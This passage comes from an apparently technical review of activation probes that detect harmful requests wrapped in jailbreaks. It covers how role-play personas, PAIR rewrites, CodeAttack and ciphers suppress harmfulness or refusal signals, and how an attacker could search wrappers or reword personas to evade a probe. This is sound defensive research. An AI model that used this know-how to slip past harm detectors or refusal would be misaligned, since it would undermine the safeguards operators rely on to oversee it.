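These results suggest that suffixes leave harm readable and that persuasion often doesn't. But all the jailbreaks in the table are harmful, so the detector would also score 100% on a wrapper that pushed every prompt towards the harmful side. The detector correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, though these came from XSTest and had no wrappers.

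*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions for three attacks, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns on Qwen-2.5-7B. The DAN persona left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed refusal. PAIR's rewrites suppressed the harmfulness signal but left refusal active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like benign ones.

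The probes He and colleagues trained in *JailbreakLens* labelled PAIR prompts harmful, while Chua and colleagues found no harmfulness signal in PAIR prompts but an active refusal signal. These results appear to conflict, but they could both be right if the *JailbreakLens* probes had learned to detect refusal. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and different PAIR prompts.

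The CodeAttack result is weaker evidence than it appears that a wrapper can remove the harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues computed the prompt-side directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Like Wang and colleagues' probes, these directions may partly reflect phrasing, so a request written as code may score low because it doesn't look like an AdvBench command. The comparison also includes no benign requests in CodeAttack's format, so it can't show whether harmful and benign code prompts still differ.

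### Reading the request instead of the last token

In most language models, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so text after the request can't change the hidden states of the request's tokens. If a wrapper only appends a suffix, κ is therefore 1 and the shift is 0 at those tokens. A probe that reads only the last token can still lose the signal. Personas and scenarios that come before the request can change its hidden states, so κ has to be measured for those wrappers.

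In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used all four combinations of style and harm, with harmful and benign requests each appearing with and without a role-play wrapper. They wrote four wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply. For every harmful request, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same wrapper. They studied models from three families and, for each model, kept only the pairs whose harmful request it refused without a wrapper.

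Their measure works much like κ. Let r be the average hidden state of the plain harmful requests minus that of the plain benign ones, and let c be the same difference for the wrapped prompts. The score is

(c·r) / (r·r).

If r = (2, 0) and c = (1.5, 0.5), the score is 3/4, so the wrapped prompts keep three quarters of the plain difference along its original direction. Subtracting one wrapped average from the other cancels any shift that the wrapper adds to both, whereas comparing wrapped harmful prompts to plain ones could mistake that shift for a change in harmfulness.

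When the wrappers stopped models from refusing, the average difference between harmful and benign requests remained strong at the tokens of the request, so these wrappers are close to additive there. At the markers that introduce the reply, the difference shrank and moved away from its original direction. Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the hidden states at those markers to reverse some of the changes the role-play had caused, and the models began to refuse again, which shows that the changes at the markers help cause the failure to refuse.

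Even so, a score near 1 doesn't guarantee an accurate probe, because the score compares averages and doesn't measure how much individual prompts vary around them. If a wrapper doubled the standard deviation of the noise without changing the averages, the score would stay at 1, but the probe would make as many errors as it would at κ = 0.5. A low score can also be misleading. If r = (2, 0) and c = (0, 2), the score is 0, although the harmful and benign averages are as far apart as before and a newly trained probe could separate them.

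For a developer, the results favour probes that can use the request's tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues knew where each request began and ended, but a deployed probe has to locate the request itself. A probe with attention pooling could learn to do this, especially if the training set places many different requests in each template.

The wrappers in this study use ordinary language and leave the request in full view, so the findings don't extend to ciphers or code. The parts of a wrapper also interacted, so one that had little effect on the model's behaviour alone could have a much larger effect alongside the others. Developers should therefore measure whole wrappers rather than add up the effects of their parts.

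### Training on both kinds of wrapped prompt

The most direct way to test whether harm stays readable inside a wrapper is to train a classifier on wrapped harmful and wrapped benign prompts and try it on new ones. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with WildJailbreak in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*.

Saglam and colleagues first looked at how the hidden states of chat models cluster at the final layer. Plain harmful and plain benign prompts were well separated from each other and from the wrapped prompts, but the wrapped harmful and wrapped benign clusters overlapped. Elsewhere in the paper, their main test for separability is whether a linear boundary can divide two sets of points without error. This test covers only the points used to fit the boundary. When there are fewer prompts than numbers in each hidden state,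 such a boundary exists for almost any labelling, so they excluded text collections that small.

They then trained a six-layer neural network on the final-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to sort prompts into the four combinations of style and harm. The table shows its errors in classifying harm on test prompts.

| Test prompts | Number | Wrong about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | 1,000 | 0 |
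| Plain harmful | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrapped benign | 210 | 55 (26%) |
| Wrapped harmful | 2,000 | 163 (8%) |

The harm signal is clearly still present in most of these wrapped prompts, but it is much harder to read than in plain ones. A rough calculation with the two-coordinate model gives a κ of about a third or less, because the signal has to be about three times as strong in plain prompts as in wrapped ones to explain the lack of errors on plain prompts. The true κ may be higher, because differences in phrasing also help separate WildJailbreak's plain prompts.

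The network's AUROC for harmful against benign prompts was 0.98, but only about 12% of the pairs behind this figure are the difficult ones, which compare a wrapped harmful prompt with a wrapped benign one. If the network ranked all the other pairs correctly, its AUROC on wrapped prompts alone would be about 0.84. The network detected style much more easily, distinguishing wrapped from plain prompts with 99.2% accuracy.

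Saglam and colleagues used a nonlinear network, so a linear probe might do worse on the same hidden states. They took those states only from the final layer and only at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found more information about refusal than about harm. The model may represent harm more clearly at other tokens or layers, so a probe trained there might make fewer errors.

A developer can use two probes to find out what a particular wrapper does. The first trains on plain prompts and the second on wrapped harmful and wrapped benign prompts in equal numbers. Both are then tested on new requests in that wrapper:

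- If the first probe has a high AUROC but poor accuracy, the wrapper has mainly shifted the scores, and crossed training should help.
- If the first has a low AUROC and the second a high one, the signal has moved, and crossed training should help here too.
- If both have a low AUROC, the signal is weak or missing at that layer and position, and the developer should try others before collecting more data.

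### When the model has not decoded the request

Balanced training is least useful for a wrapper that hides the request from the model. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests in a cipher, and the hidden states at the probe's layer reflect only a string of odd characters. The probe can lower its training loss on these prompts only by memorising them, which won't help with new requests, so the best it can do is give all new ones the same score.

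Chua and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned models to connect the harmfulness signal to refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. They explain that the method strengthens a signal the model already has, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. Adding preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 6%. This training changes the language model itself, and it may have taught the model to refuse requests in CodeAttack's format. The over-refusal tests can't rule this out because they didn't include harmless requests in that format.

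Probing a later layer may help if the model decodes the request partway through the network. In *JailbreakLens*, probes classified AutoDAN's prompts as safe in early layers and harmful in late ones, although the late-layer probes may have been detecting refusal. If the model never decodes the request, it can't give a useful answer, so missing it does little harm. The dangerous wrappers are the ones the model decodes only after the point where the probe reads.

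Harmfulness can become readable while the model is writing its reply. Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the replies and computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from them. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts clustered with other harmful replies, even though the PAIR prompts themselves had shown no harmfulness signal. This makes it unlikely that PAIR had just softened the requests into harmless ones. Replies to CodeAttack prompts also separated from benign replies, but their signal was weaker than for the other attacks.

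*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a reply of only masked tokens and fill it in over several steps. A classifier can therefore read the reply's positions before they contain any words. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.008 for benign requests that the model refused, so the classifier wasn't simply detecting refusal. However, a tenth of the refused benign requests scored above 0.917, which suggests that refusal affected some of the scores. Ordinary language models have no reply to read in advance, so a probe on response tokens can only be used once the model starts writing.

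Waiting to probe the reply means the service must either hold back the first part of each reply or risk showing the user harmful text before the probe can stop it. The probe also needs its own training data, including harmless replies to wrapped requests. For standard encodings such as Base64, it is simpler to decode the text with ordinary software and run the probe on the result, but that won't work for a private code defined in the prompt.

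## Why training on known wrappers might or might not carry over to new ones

A deployed probe will encounter wrappers that were not in its training data. Whether it handles them depends on how much they differ from the wrappers it trained on, and attacks described as "new" can differ a little or a lot.

### Degrees of novelty

The table lists six degrees of wrapper novelty for a probe trained on the sea captain persona, a few other personas, and two encodings (rot13 and Base64).

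| Degree | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New request | The request | The sea captain prompt with a request on an unfamiliar topic |
| Paraphrased template | The wording | "Answer as Tom, an old sailor who speaks in verse" |
| New combination | The pairing of known wrappers | The sea captain prompt with its request in rot13 |
| New template | The set-up, but not how it works | A medieval innkeeper who speaks in proverbs |
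| New family | How the wrapper works | An optimised suffix |
| Designed attack | The attacker's use of the probe | A prompt revised until the probe stops flagging it |

Success at one degree of novelty doesn't imply success at the next. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector on harmful goals that were not in its calibration data and found only a small drop in performance in most cases. New requests like these are the mildest degree of novelty.

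Attack types with different names can also be less novel than they seem. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on one of six types of prompt injection at a time and tested each probe on all six. The probes ranked attacks perfectly and stayed reasonably well calibrated on types they had not seen. But the six types, which include "ignore injection" and "fake completion", all plant an instruction in text that the model reads, so they are closer to templates within one family than to six families. The probes also only had to separate attacked text from clean text, so they could have succeeded by detecting a style common to all six.

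It is hard to tell whether some ciphers belong to a known family of wrappers. A cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet works like rot13, so it is a new template in a known family. A private code defined in the prompt is also an encoding, but the model has to learn it on the spot, and the hidden states may be very different from those for Base64. A developer can check by wrapping the same requests in the private code and in Base64, then comparing the average shift each causes in the hidden states. If the shifts point in very different directions, the developer should treat the private code as a new family.

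Training on single wrappers may also fail to carry over to combinations, because wrappers can interact. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the parts of a role-play wrapper do, so adding the shifts from separate wrappers gives only a first estimate of their combined shift. A probe that is unaffected by the sea captain wrapper and by rot13 separately could still be affected by the two together.

An attacker who can see a probe's decisions may only need to reword a persona from the training data to get past the probe. A probe could therefore pass a test on a new family of templates and still fail against a determined attacker who uses a family it was trained on.

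### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting a probe to work on a new family rests on four premises:

1. The model represents harm in a form shared across styles.
2. Crossed training removes the probe's reason to use the styles it covers.
3. The new family's shift in hidden states consists mostly of shifts already covered in training, or has little effect on the score.
4. The new wrapper leaves harm readable.

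If all four premises hold, the probe detects the usual harm signal inside the new wrapper and its threshold still works. If only premise 3 fails, every score in the new wrapper shifts by the same amount. The probe still ranks harmful requests above benign ones within that wrapper, but its threshold is in the wrong place. If premise 1 or 4 fails, the ranking also gets worse, and moving the threshold won't fix it.

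Whether premise 4 holds depends on the wrapper. It seems that a probe can still detect harm at the request's tokens when the wrapper is role-play, but it may not be able to when the wrapper is code or a cipher. The best answer to this concern is that a wrapper the model can't decode is useless to the attacker, and that harm may become detectable once the model starts its reply.

### Whether harm has a shared form

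If premise 1 holds, a method trained on plain harmful requests should also work on wrapped ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a result like this for a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. When its harmful training examples were all plain requests, the defence rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks and let through 98.5% of benign prompts. Adding human-written templates and optimised suffixes to the harmful examples raised the rejection rate only to 96.6%.

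This support is indirect because the defence changes the model's behaviour, while a probe only reads its hidden states. A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that the defence responds to harm. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also trained on plain harmful prompts, flagged most benign prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template.

*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on known wrappers will carry over to new ones. It compares textual jailbreaks with physical ones, in which harmless-looking words lead to a harmful action. In three small models, the weights of the textual probe and the physical probe were 71° to 78° apart. At 76°, a signal along one direction has only about a quarter of its strength along the other. The textual probe alone caught only 20% to 38% of the physical jailbreaks.

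However, the two types differ in the kind of harm as well as in style. The result suggests that a model may have several harm signals, and that a developer would need more kinds of harmful request, rather than more wrappers, to cover them. The angle may also overstate the difference, since each probe fits some noise and cues specific to its own training data. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for a familiar kind of harm in a new wrapper than for an unfamiliar kind.

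### What crossed data leaves in place

Premise 2 covers only the styles in the training set. Even for those styles, a max-margin probe can use the wrapper at ρ = 0 if harm is easier to read in some combinations than in others. Cues outside the wrapper, such as "How can I" in WildJailbreak, may also still predict the label.

A probe relies more on leftover cues when harm is harder to detect. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyses a linear model with one feature that determines the label and another that only correlates with it, and finds that noise in the first feature shifts weight to the second. The same happens in the two-coordinate model. Suppose x₂ is a leftover cue with β = 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If the harm signal α falls from 1 to 0.25, the cue's weight relative to harm rises from 0.19 to 0.77, and the share of benign prompts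 with the cue that the probe flags rises from 34% to 95%. Adding many ciphers that obscure the request could therefore make a probe rely more on any cues the developer failed to balance.

Developers can test for this problem before deployment. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes tests based on token frequency, template length and shortened benign queries to find probes that respond to surface features. It also compares choosing which layer to probe by AUROC on the training data with choosing it by performance on new templates. The second method is safer because the layer with the best training score may be the one where style is easiest to detect.

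### The geometry of an unseen shift

Premise 3 is the claim that w·d, the change in score from a new wrapper's shift d, is small.

Suppose the training set contains k wrappers with shifts d₁ to d_k, and crossed training makes the probe ignore all of them. Then w·dᵢ = 0 for every i from 1 to k. These k equations constrain w in at most k directions. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, even Wu and Wei's 261 wrappers would leave w unconstrained in at least 3,835 of them.

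The new shift can be split into a part made of known shifts and a remainder r at right angles to all of them:

d = c₁d₁ + … + c_k d_k + r

The probe ignores the known part, so the score changes by w·r. How much of d is left in r depends on how similar the wrappers are. Ball and colleagues found a range of cosine similarities between shifts, with 0.5 in the middle. If every pair of shifts, including pairs with the new one, had a similarity of 0.5, 24 known shifts would cover 48% of d's squared length. r would still be 72% as long as d, and adding more wrappers could never raise the covered share above 50%.

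Real shifts are less regular, and a new family might be very close to one known wrapper. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that three dissimilar methods, including optimised suffixes, change a model's attention in similar ways. But similar attention changes may not produce the same shift at the layer a probe reads. The overlap that Ball and colleagues measured is too small to support premise 3 by itself, so the premise also requires the rest of the shift to have little effect on the score.

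Training on known wrappers will often carry over to new ones. Suppose a third coordinate, x₃, is 0 in every training prompt. Its weight doesn't affect the training loss, so regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces that weight to 0. A new wrapper that moves x₃ to 10 then leaves every score unchanged, even though it is very unusual. Without regularisation, the weight stays at its starting value, and if that value was random, the new wrapper could move the scores in either direction. Even then, if the part of a wrapper's shift not covered in training points in a random direction, it would usually do little harm, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64.

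Shifts are dangerous when they are along directions the probe needs. In the two-coordinate model with α = 1, a probe that ignores style misses 16% of harmful prompts. If a new wrapper shifts the harm coordinate by −1.5, the average for wrapped harmful prompts falls from 1 to −0.5, and the miss rate rises to 69%. The false positive rate on wrapped benign prompts falls from 16% to less than 1%. The AUROC on prompts in the new wrapper is still 0.92, so a developer who had examples of the wrapper could fix the problem by lowering the threshold. Regularisation can't prevent this error, because a probe with no weight on the harm coordinate would be useless. Jailbreaks may also produce such shifts more often than random wrappers would, because attackers keep the prompts that weaken the model's response to harm.

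Directions that vary only slightly in training are another risk. Suppose x₃ averages 0.1 in harmful prompts and −0.1 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It separates the classes as well as the harm coordinate does, but on a tenth of the scale, so the linear discriminant gives it ten times the weight. Using x₃ lowers the probe's miss rate to 8%, but a new wrapper that shifts x₃ by only −0.3 raises it to 76%.

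Regularisation helps here. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues note in *Anchor regression* (2018) that a ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, has the same effect as training for random measurement error in every input. Training for error with a variance of 0.1 gives the two coordinates equal weights. The miss rate without the new wrapper is then 14% rather than 8%, but the same shift of −0.3 raises it only to 21%.

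An attacker can also search for a wrapper that lowers the probe's scores a lot. Suppose that new wrappers shift the scores along the harm coordinate by random amounts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average miss rate over these wrappers is 19%, which could be taken for successful transfer. But if an attacker tried 1,000 of them, the one that best evades the probe would typically lower the scores by about 1.6, for a miss rate of 73%. To find it, the attacker would need some way to learn which prompts the probe flags, and the wrapper would still have to jailbreak the model.

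### The cost of ignoring known shifts

Training on more wrappers pushes the probe to ignore more directions, some of which may contain information about harm. Suppose noise is equal in every direction, and the shifts caused by the training wrappers account for a share s of the squared length of the harm direction. If the probe ignores those shifts completely, the harm signal falls from 1 to √(1 − s). At s = 0.75 the signal halves, and the miss rate rises from 16% to 31%, even on plain prompts. A crossed training set would not push the probe quite this far, because losing the signal also raises the training loss.

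If the shifts were random, the miss rate would rise only slightly, to 17%. In a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, 261 random directions would account for only about 6% of the harm direction's squared length. Wrappers that affect the model's representation of harm would raise the miss rate more.

Anchor regression was designed for this kind of trade-off. It fits a linear model to data from known groups, such as laboratories or time periods, and penalizes errors that are predictable from the group. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that protecting against arbitrarily large shifts is usually too conservative because it lowers accuracy on ordinary data, so the developer chooses the strength of the penalty, γ. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), setting γ to 5 protects against shifts about 2.2 (√5) times as large as those in the training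 data.

This protection applies only in directions where the training groups differ. By analogy, training on personas might prepare a probe for a longer, more elaborate persona, but it would not guarantee that the probe works on a suffix that shifts hidden states in an unrelated direction.

### How many environments invariant learning needs

Researchers have studied a related problem called invariant learning. The training data comes from several environments. Some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while for other features it varies. The aim is a classifier that uses only the stable features and so works in a new environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when a popular method for this succeeds.

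In the linear case, the method requires more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Each environment removes one degree of freedom, as each known shift does for a probe. If style had 300 dimensions and each of 261 wrappers counted as an environment, a solution could still depend on 40 dimensions of style. That solution would have a lower training error than the classifier that ignores style, so the method would select it.

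Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is worse. They construct a classifier that behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments but relies on the unstable features in any environment that differs enough from them. If the correlation between those features and the label reverses there, the classifier is wrong almost every time. Only training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments rule this out.

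These are worst-case results. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, also presents a theory that requires many environments, but reports that two were often enough in experiments.

A crossed training set also makes the problem easier. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the unstable features predict the label within each environment, so the learner has to separate correlations that hold across environments from those that don't. A developer can put equal numbers of harmful and benign requests in each wrapper, so that the wrapper's style doesn't predict the label. The theory applies more directly to cues that the developer hasn't balanced, such as the phrasing typical of one source of harmful requests. For those cues, drawing requests from many sources is a better safeguard than adding templates.

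### Counterfactually edited text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to break misleading correlations by paying people to change film reviews from positive to negative, or the reverse, with as few edits as possible. A support vector machine trained on the original reviews classified about 80% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 51% of the edited ones. Training on both original and edited reviews raised these figures to 84% and 87%. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" had predicted the label in the original reviews, but editors had no reason to change them, so in the combined data they appeared with both labels and stopped being predictive.

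The edited reviews also helped on unfamiliar text. Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of classifier on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or a mix of original and edited. The mix gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons on product reviews, tweets and business reviews. For BERT, a pretrained language model, it raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on the original film reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%.

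In a crossed training set, the matched requests resemble these edits more closely than the wrappers do. Changing a question about counterfeit banknotes into one about stage money flips the label and leaves the rest of the text alone, whereas putting both questions in a persona prompt changes their style without affecting their labels. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that augmentation that preserves the label stops a model from reacting too much to irrelevant changes, while edits that flip the label stop it from reacting too little to relevant ones.

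Joshi and He also found that minimal edits can make useful features look irrelevant. If editors always flip the label by changing one feature, the label changes while every other feature stays the same, including useful ones. In their linear model, training on the edited data works worse than training on unedited data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by squared strength.

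They observed a similar effect in a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that only inserted words was right on 79.3% of new examples of that kind, but on only 55.0% of examples where the edit added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same amount of unedited data was right on 69.3% of the negation examples.

The harmless twins used to train a harm probe should vary in how they differ from the harmful requests. If every twin replaces a dangerous object with a safe one, the probe may learn to detect only the object. It could then give the same score to a thief and a worried shopkeeper who both ask about shoplifting methods, because only their purposes differ.

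Variety seems to matter more than the edits themselves. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but added more types of edit, accuracy on a different dataset rose. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples were no better than a similar number of ordinary new ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), looser edits written by a language model beat minimal human edits on most unfamiliar datasets. This is a reason to mix matched pairs with freely written requests rather than rely on pairs alone.

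### Image corruptions

The closest precedent for a wrapper is image distortion in computer vision. Blurring a photograph of a dog or adding noise to it changes its style but not its label. Researchers usually apply such distortions to every class, as in a crossed training set.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on various distortions. A network trained on one distortion outperformed people on that distortion but often gained nothing on others. They also trained networks on every distortion except one, which was either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white). These networks did well on the eight distortions they had trained on, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise correctly. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that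 noise scored above 70%. Although the two types of noise look alike to people, training on one helped little with the other.

This result is discouraging for a new attack family, but Geirhos and colleagues trained each network from scratch, so it had to learn what a dog looks like from the distorted images alone. A probe has an advantage because it reads the hidden states of a language model that has already learned from a huge range of text, including fiction, code and other languages. Noise also damages the image itself, so it is more like a cipher that scrambles the request than a persona that leaves it readable.

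In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found a way to predict which distortions a network would handle. They represented each distortion by the average change it makes to a network's internal features, which is how a developer would estimate a wrapper's shift. For 512 combinations of training distortions, they measured the distance from each test distortion to the nearest training example. This distance predicted the network's error well for 12 of the 15 test distortions, with rank correlations above 0.6. It also predicted error well when they kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted only its normalisation statistics, which is closer to training a probe on a fixed model.

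Mintun and colleagues then built a benchmark of distortions unlike those in the standard one. Both benchmarks were about equally hard for a network with only ordinary training. The table shows error rates on ImageNet images for that network and for networks trained with two augmentation methods. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix combines several common transformations.

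| Training | Error on the standard distortions | Error on dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on the standard benchmark, but on the new one Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. All the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested did worse on the new distortions, though broader methods generally lost less. In a separate experiment, a network needed only a small fraction of its training images to resemble a test distortion in order to do well on it. These results favour training a probe on a few examples of each of many wrappers rather than on many examples of a few wrappers.

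A developer could use the same distance to guess which new wrappers will cause errors, but for a linear probe the direction of the shift also matters. A distant wrapper has no effect on the probe's score if its shift is at right angles to w, and a nearby one can cause many errors if its shift points along w. The developer should therefore also calculate w·d, which requires only a sample of benign requests with and without the wrapper. This calculation doesn't test premise 4, which would also require harmful requests.

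Mintun and colleagues recommend treating distortions as a dataset, with some for training, some for validation and dissimilar ones for the final test. The standard benchmark has only 15 types of distortion, so a method can fit them closely without becoming robust in general. A probe tested on only a few familiar templates can likewise fit those templates without becoming robust in general.

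## Tests on attacks left out of training

To find out whether crossed training helps a probe with new attack families, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on plain, one-sided and crossed data, then test all three on families left out of training. No published study appears to have done this with activation probes. Several have done part of it, but most did not include wrapped benign prompts in the test. Without those prompts, a probe that detects only attack style can pass.

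### The held-out family test

The three training sets would contain the same requests and differ only in how many of them are wrapped.

| Training set | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | All plain | All plain |
| One-sided | Half wrapped | All plain |
| Crossed | Half wrapped | Half wrapped |

The researcher would then take five steps:

1. Withhold every member of one attack family, such as all encodings, from training, from the choice of layer and from the choice of threshold.
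2. Train a probe of the same design on each set.
3. Set each probe's threshold on the same benign prompts, some plain and some in the training wrappers.
4. Put new harmful requests and matched benign ones into the withheld wrappers, and record the detection rate, the false positive rate and the AUROC within each wrapper.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other family.

Comparing the crossed probe with the one-sided probe would show what the wrapped benign prompts contribute. Comparing the crossed probe with the plain probe would show whether training on wrappers helps with attack families left out of training, or only with those included.

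The two-coordinate model shows why step 4 needs benign requests. Suppose that, as before, α = 1 and β = 3, and that the withheld wrapper moves the style coordinate just as the training wrappers did. Each probe uses the linear discriminant, with its threshold midway between the two classes' average scores.

| Training set | Wrapped harmful prompts caught | Plain benign prompts flagged | Wrapped benign prompts flagged |
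|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 98% | 9% | 59% |
| Crossed | 84% | 16% | 16% |

The one-sided set does better on wrapped harmful and plain benign prompts, but the last column reverses that ranking, so testing only those two kinds of prompt would be misleading. A probe trained on plain data would match the crossed one here, but only because this model has no overlap between the wrapper's shift and the harm direction, which may not be true of real wrappers.

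An experiment with ciphers shows the same problem in real data. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a harm classifier on plain prompts and tested it on prompts encoded in Base64, rot13 or a Caesar cipher. Their classifier used attention weights instead of hidden states. They inserted three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and recorded how strongly the last token attended to them in each attention head. A set of decision trees then turned those numbers into a score.

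| Test prompts | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neither class encoded | 0.985 |
| Only harmful prompts encoded | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Both classes encoded | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The classifier seems to handle ciphers fairly well when only the harmful prompts are encoded, but it does no better than chance when the benign prompts are encoded too. Luo and colleagues also tried a statistic that measures only how evenly a text uses different characters. Although this statistic doesn't measure harm, it outperformed the classifier when only the harmful prompts were encoded, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Its AUROC was 0.513 when no prompts were encoded.

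The classifier was trained only on plain prompts, so its result on fully encoded prompts doesn't show whether the harm signal was missing or had only moved. Adding encoded prompts from both classes to the training data would help settle this.

A researcher could run much of the held-out family test on data that already exists. Wu and Wei put matched harmful and benign prompts into the same 257 templates and four encodings. Withholding the encodings would give one held-out family, and grouping the templates by how they work would give more. Replacing the wrapped benign prompts with plain ones would produce the one-sided set. This data has no optimised suffixes or model-written rewrites, so the researcher would have to add those. The researcher should also remove the refusal that ends every wrapped example, because a probe that screens incoming prompts would never receive it.

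### Probes trained on plain prompts

The version of the experiment that trains probes on plain prompts has the most evidence. Doda trained last-token probes this way and tested them on harmful requests from SorryBench, first plain and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. The requests were the same in both tests, so differences in topic can't explain the drop in detection. The table also includes a second detector, which Doda trained on the same plain data to read all of the user's tokens.

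| Model | Last-token probe: plain harmful caught | Last-token probe: wrapped harmful caught | Last-token probe: XSTest flagged | Second detector: wrapped harmful caught | Second detector: XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The probes passed the hidden state through a layer of 64 numbers, which may have been too narrow to hold the information needed for detection. Doda tested this by widening the layer to 1,024 numbers. Detection of wrapped prompts rose by about six points on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell by about eight points on OLMo3. The position where the probe was applied mattered more than the layer's width. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all of them the same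 probe gave a high score at the request's tokens.

The second detector uses two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states. One is fitted to plain harmful prompts and the other to plain benign ones. For a prompt of T tokens with hidden states z, compressed to 64 numbers each, the score is

s(z) = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)].

A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful prompts better. This detector was not trained on any jailbreaks, but it caught nearly all the wrapped harmful prompts and flagged fewer XSTest questions than the probes did.

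The numbers are impressive, but all the benign test prompts were plain requests without templates. A long role-play template might resemble the harmful sequences more than the benign ones, whatever request it contains. If so, the detector would also flag the bread question inside the template. Running it on benign requests in the same HarmBench templates would be an easy way to test whether it detects harm. Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool, not as one to deploy.

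Other results for probes trained without jailbreaks vary widely. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that such probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues got much lower figures with a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts from general collections. They tested it on twelve types of jailbreak that were not in its training data, and set its threshold using real users' benign prompts from ToxicChat.

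| Model | Average AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The choice of benign prompts probably accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. The Llama-2 probe caught 95.4% of attacks, instead of 70.5%, when Tehabsim and colleagues set its 5% threshold on Dolly's curated instructions. But that threshold was too low for real users, because the probe flagged about a fifth of ToxicChat's benign prompts. *Obfuscated Activations* took its benign test prompts from UltraChat and XSTest, which also supplied its benign training data. The two studies also used different attacks and models, which may explain some of the difference.

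The probe did far worse on SAA, an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix, than it did on average. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught none of these prompts on any of the four models. At 5%, it caught 46.6% on Mistral and almost none on the others. A simple detector of improbable text caught all of them on three models and about a quarter on Vicuna at the 1% rate. Across all twelve types of attack, however, that detector averaged only 9% to 17%. These results support running a separate style detector for optimised suffixes alongside a probe for harm.

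Several of the twelve attack types that Tehabsim and colleagues call families work the same way. Two are suffix attacks, two have a language model refine the prompt over several rounds, and three are versions of one persuasion method that differ in which model wrote the text. Grouping these leaves eight families. An average over the twelve types counts the persuasion method three times and translation once, so it partly depends on which attacks the collection includes.

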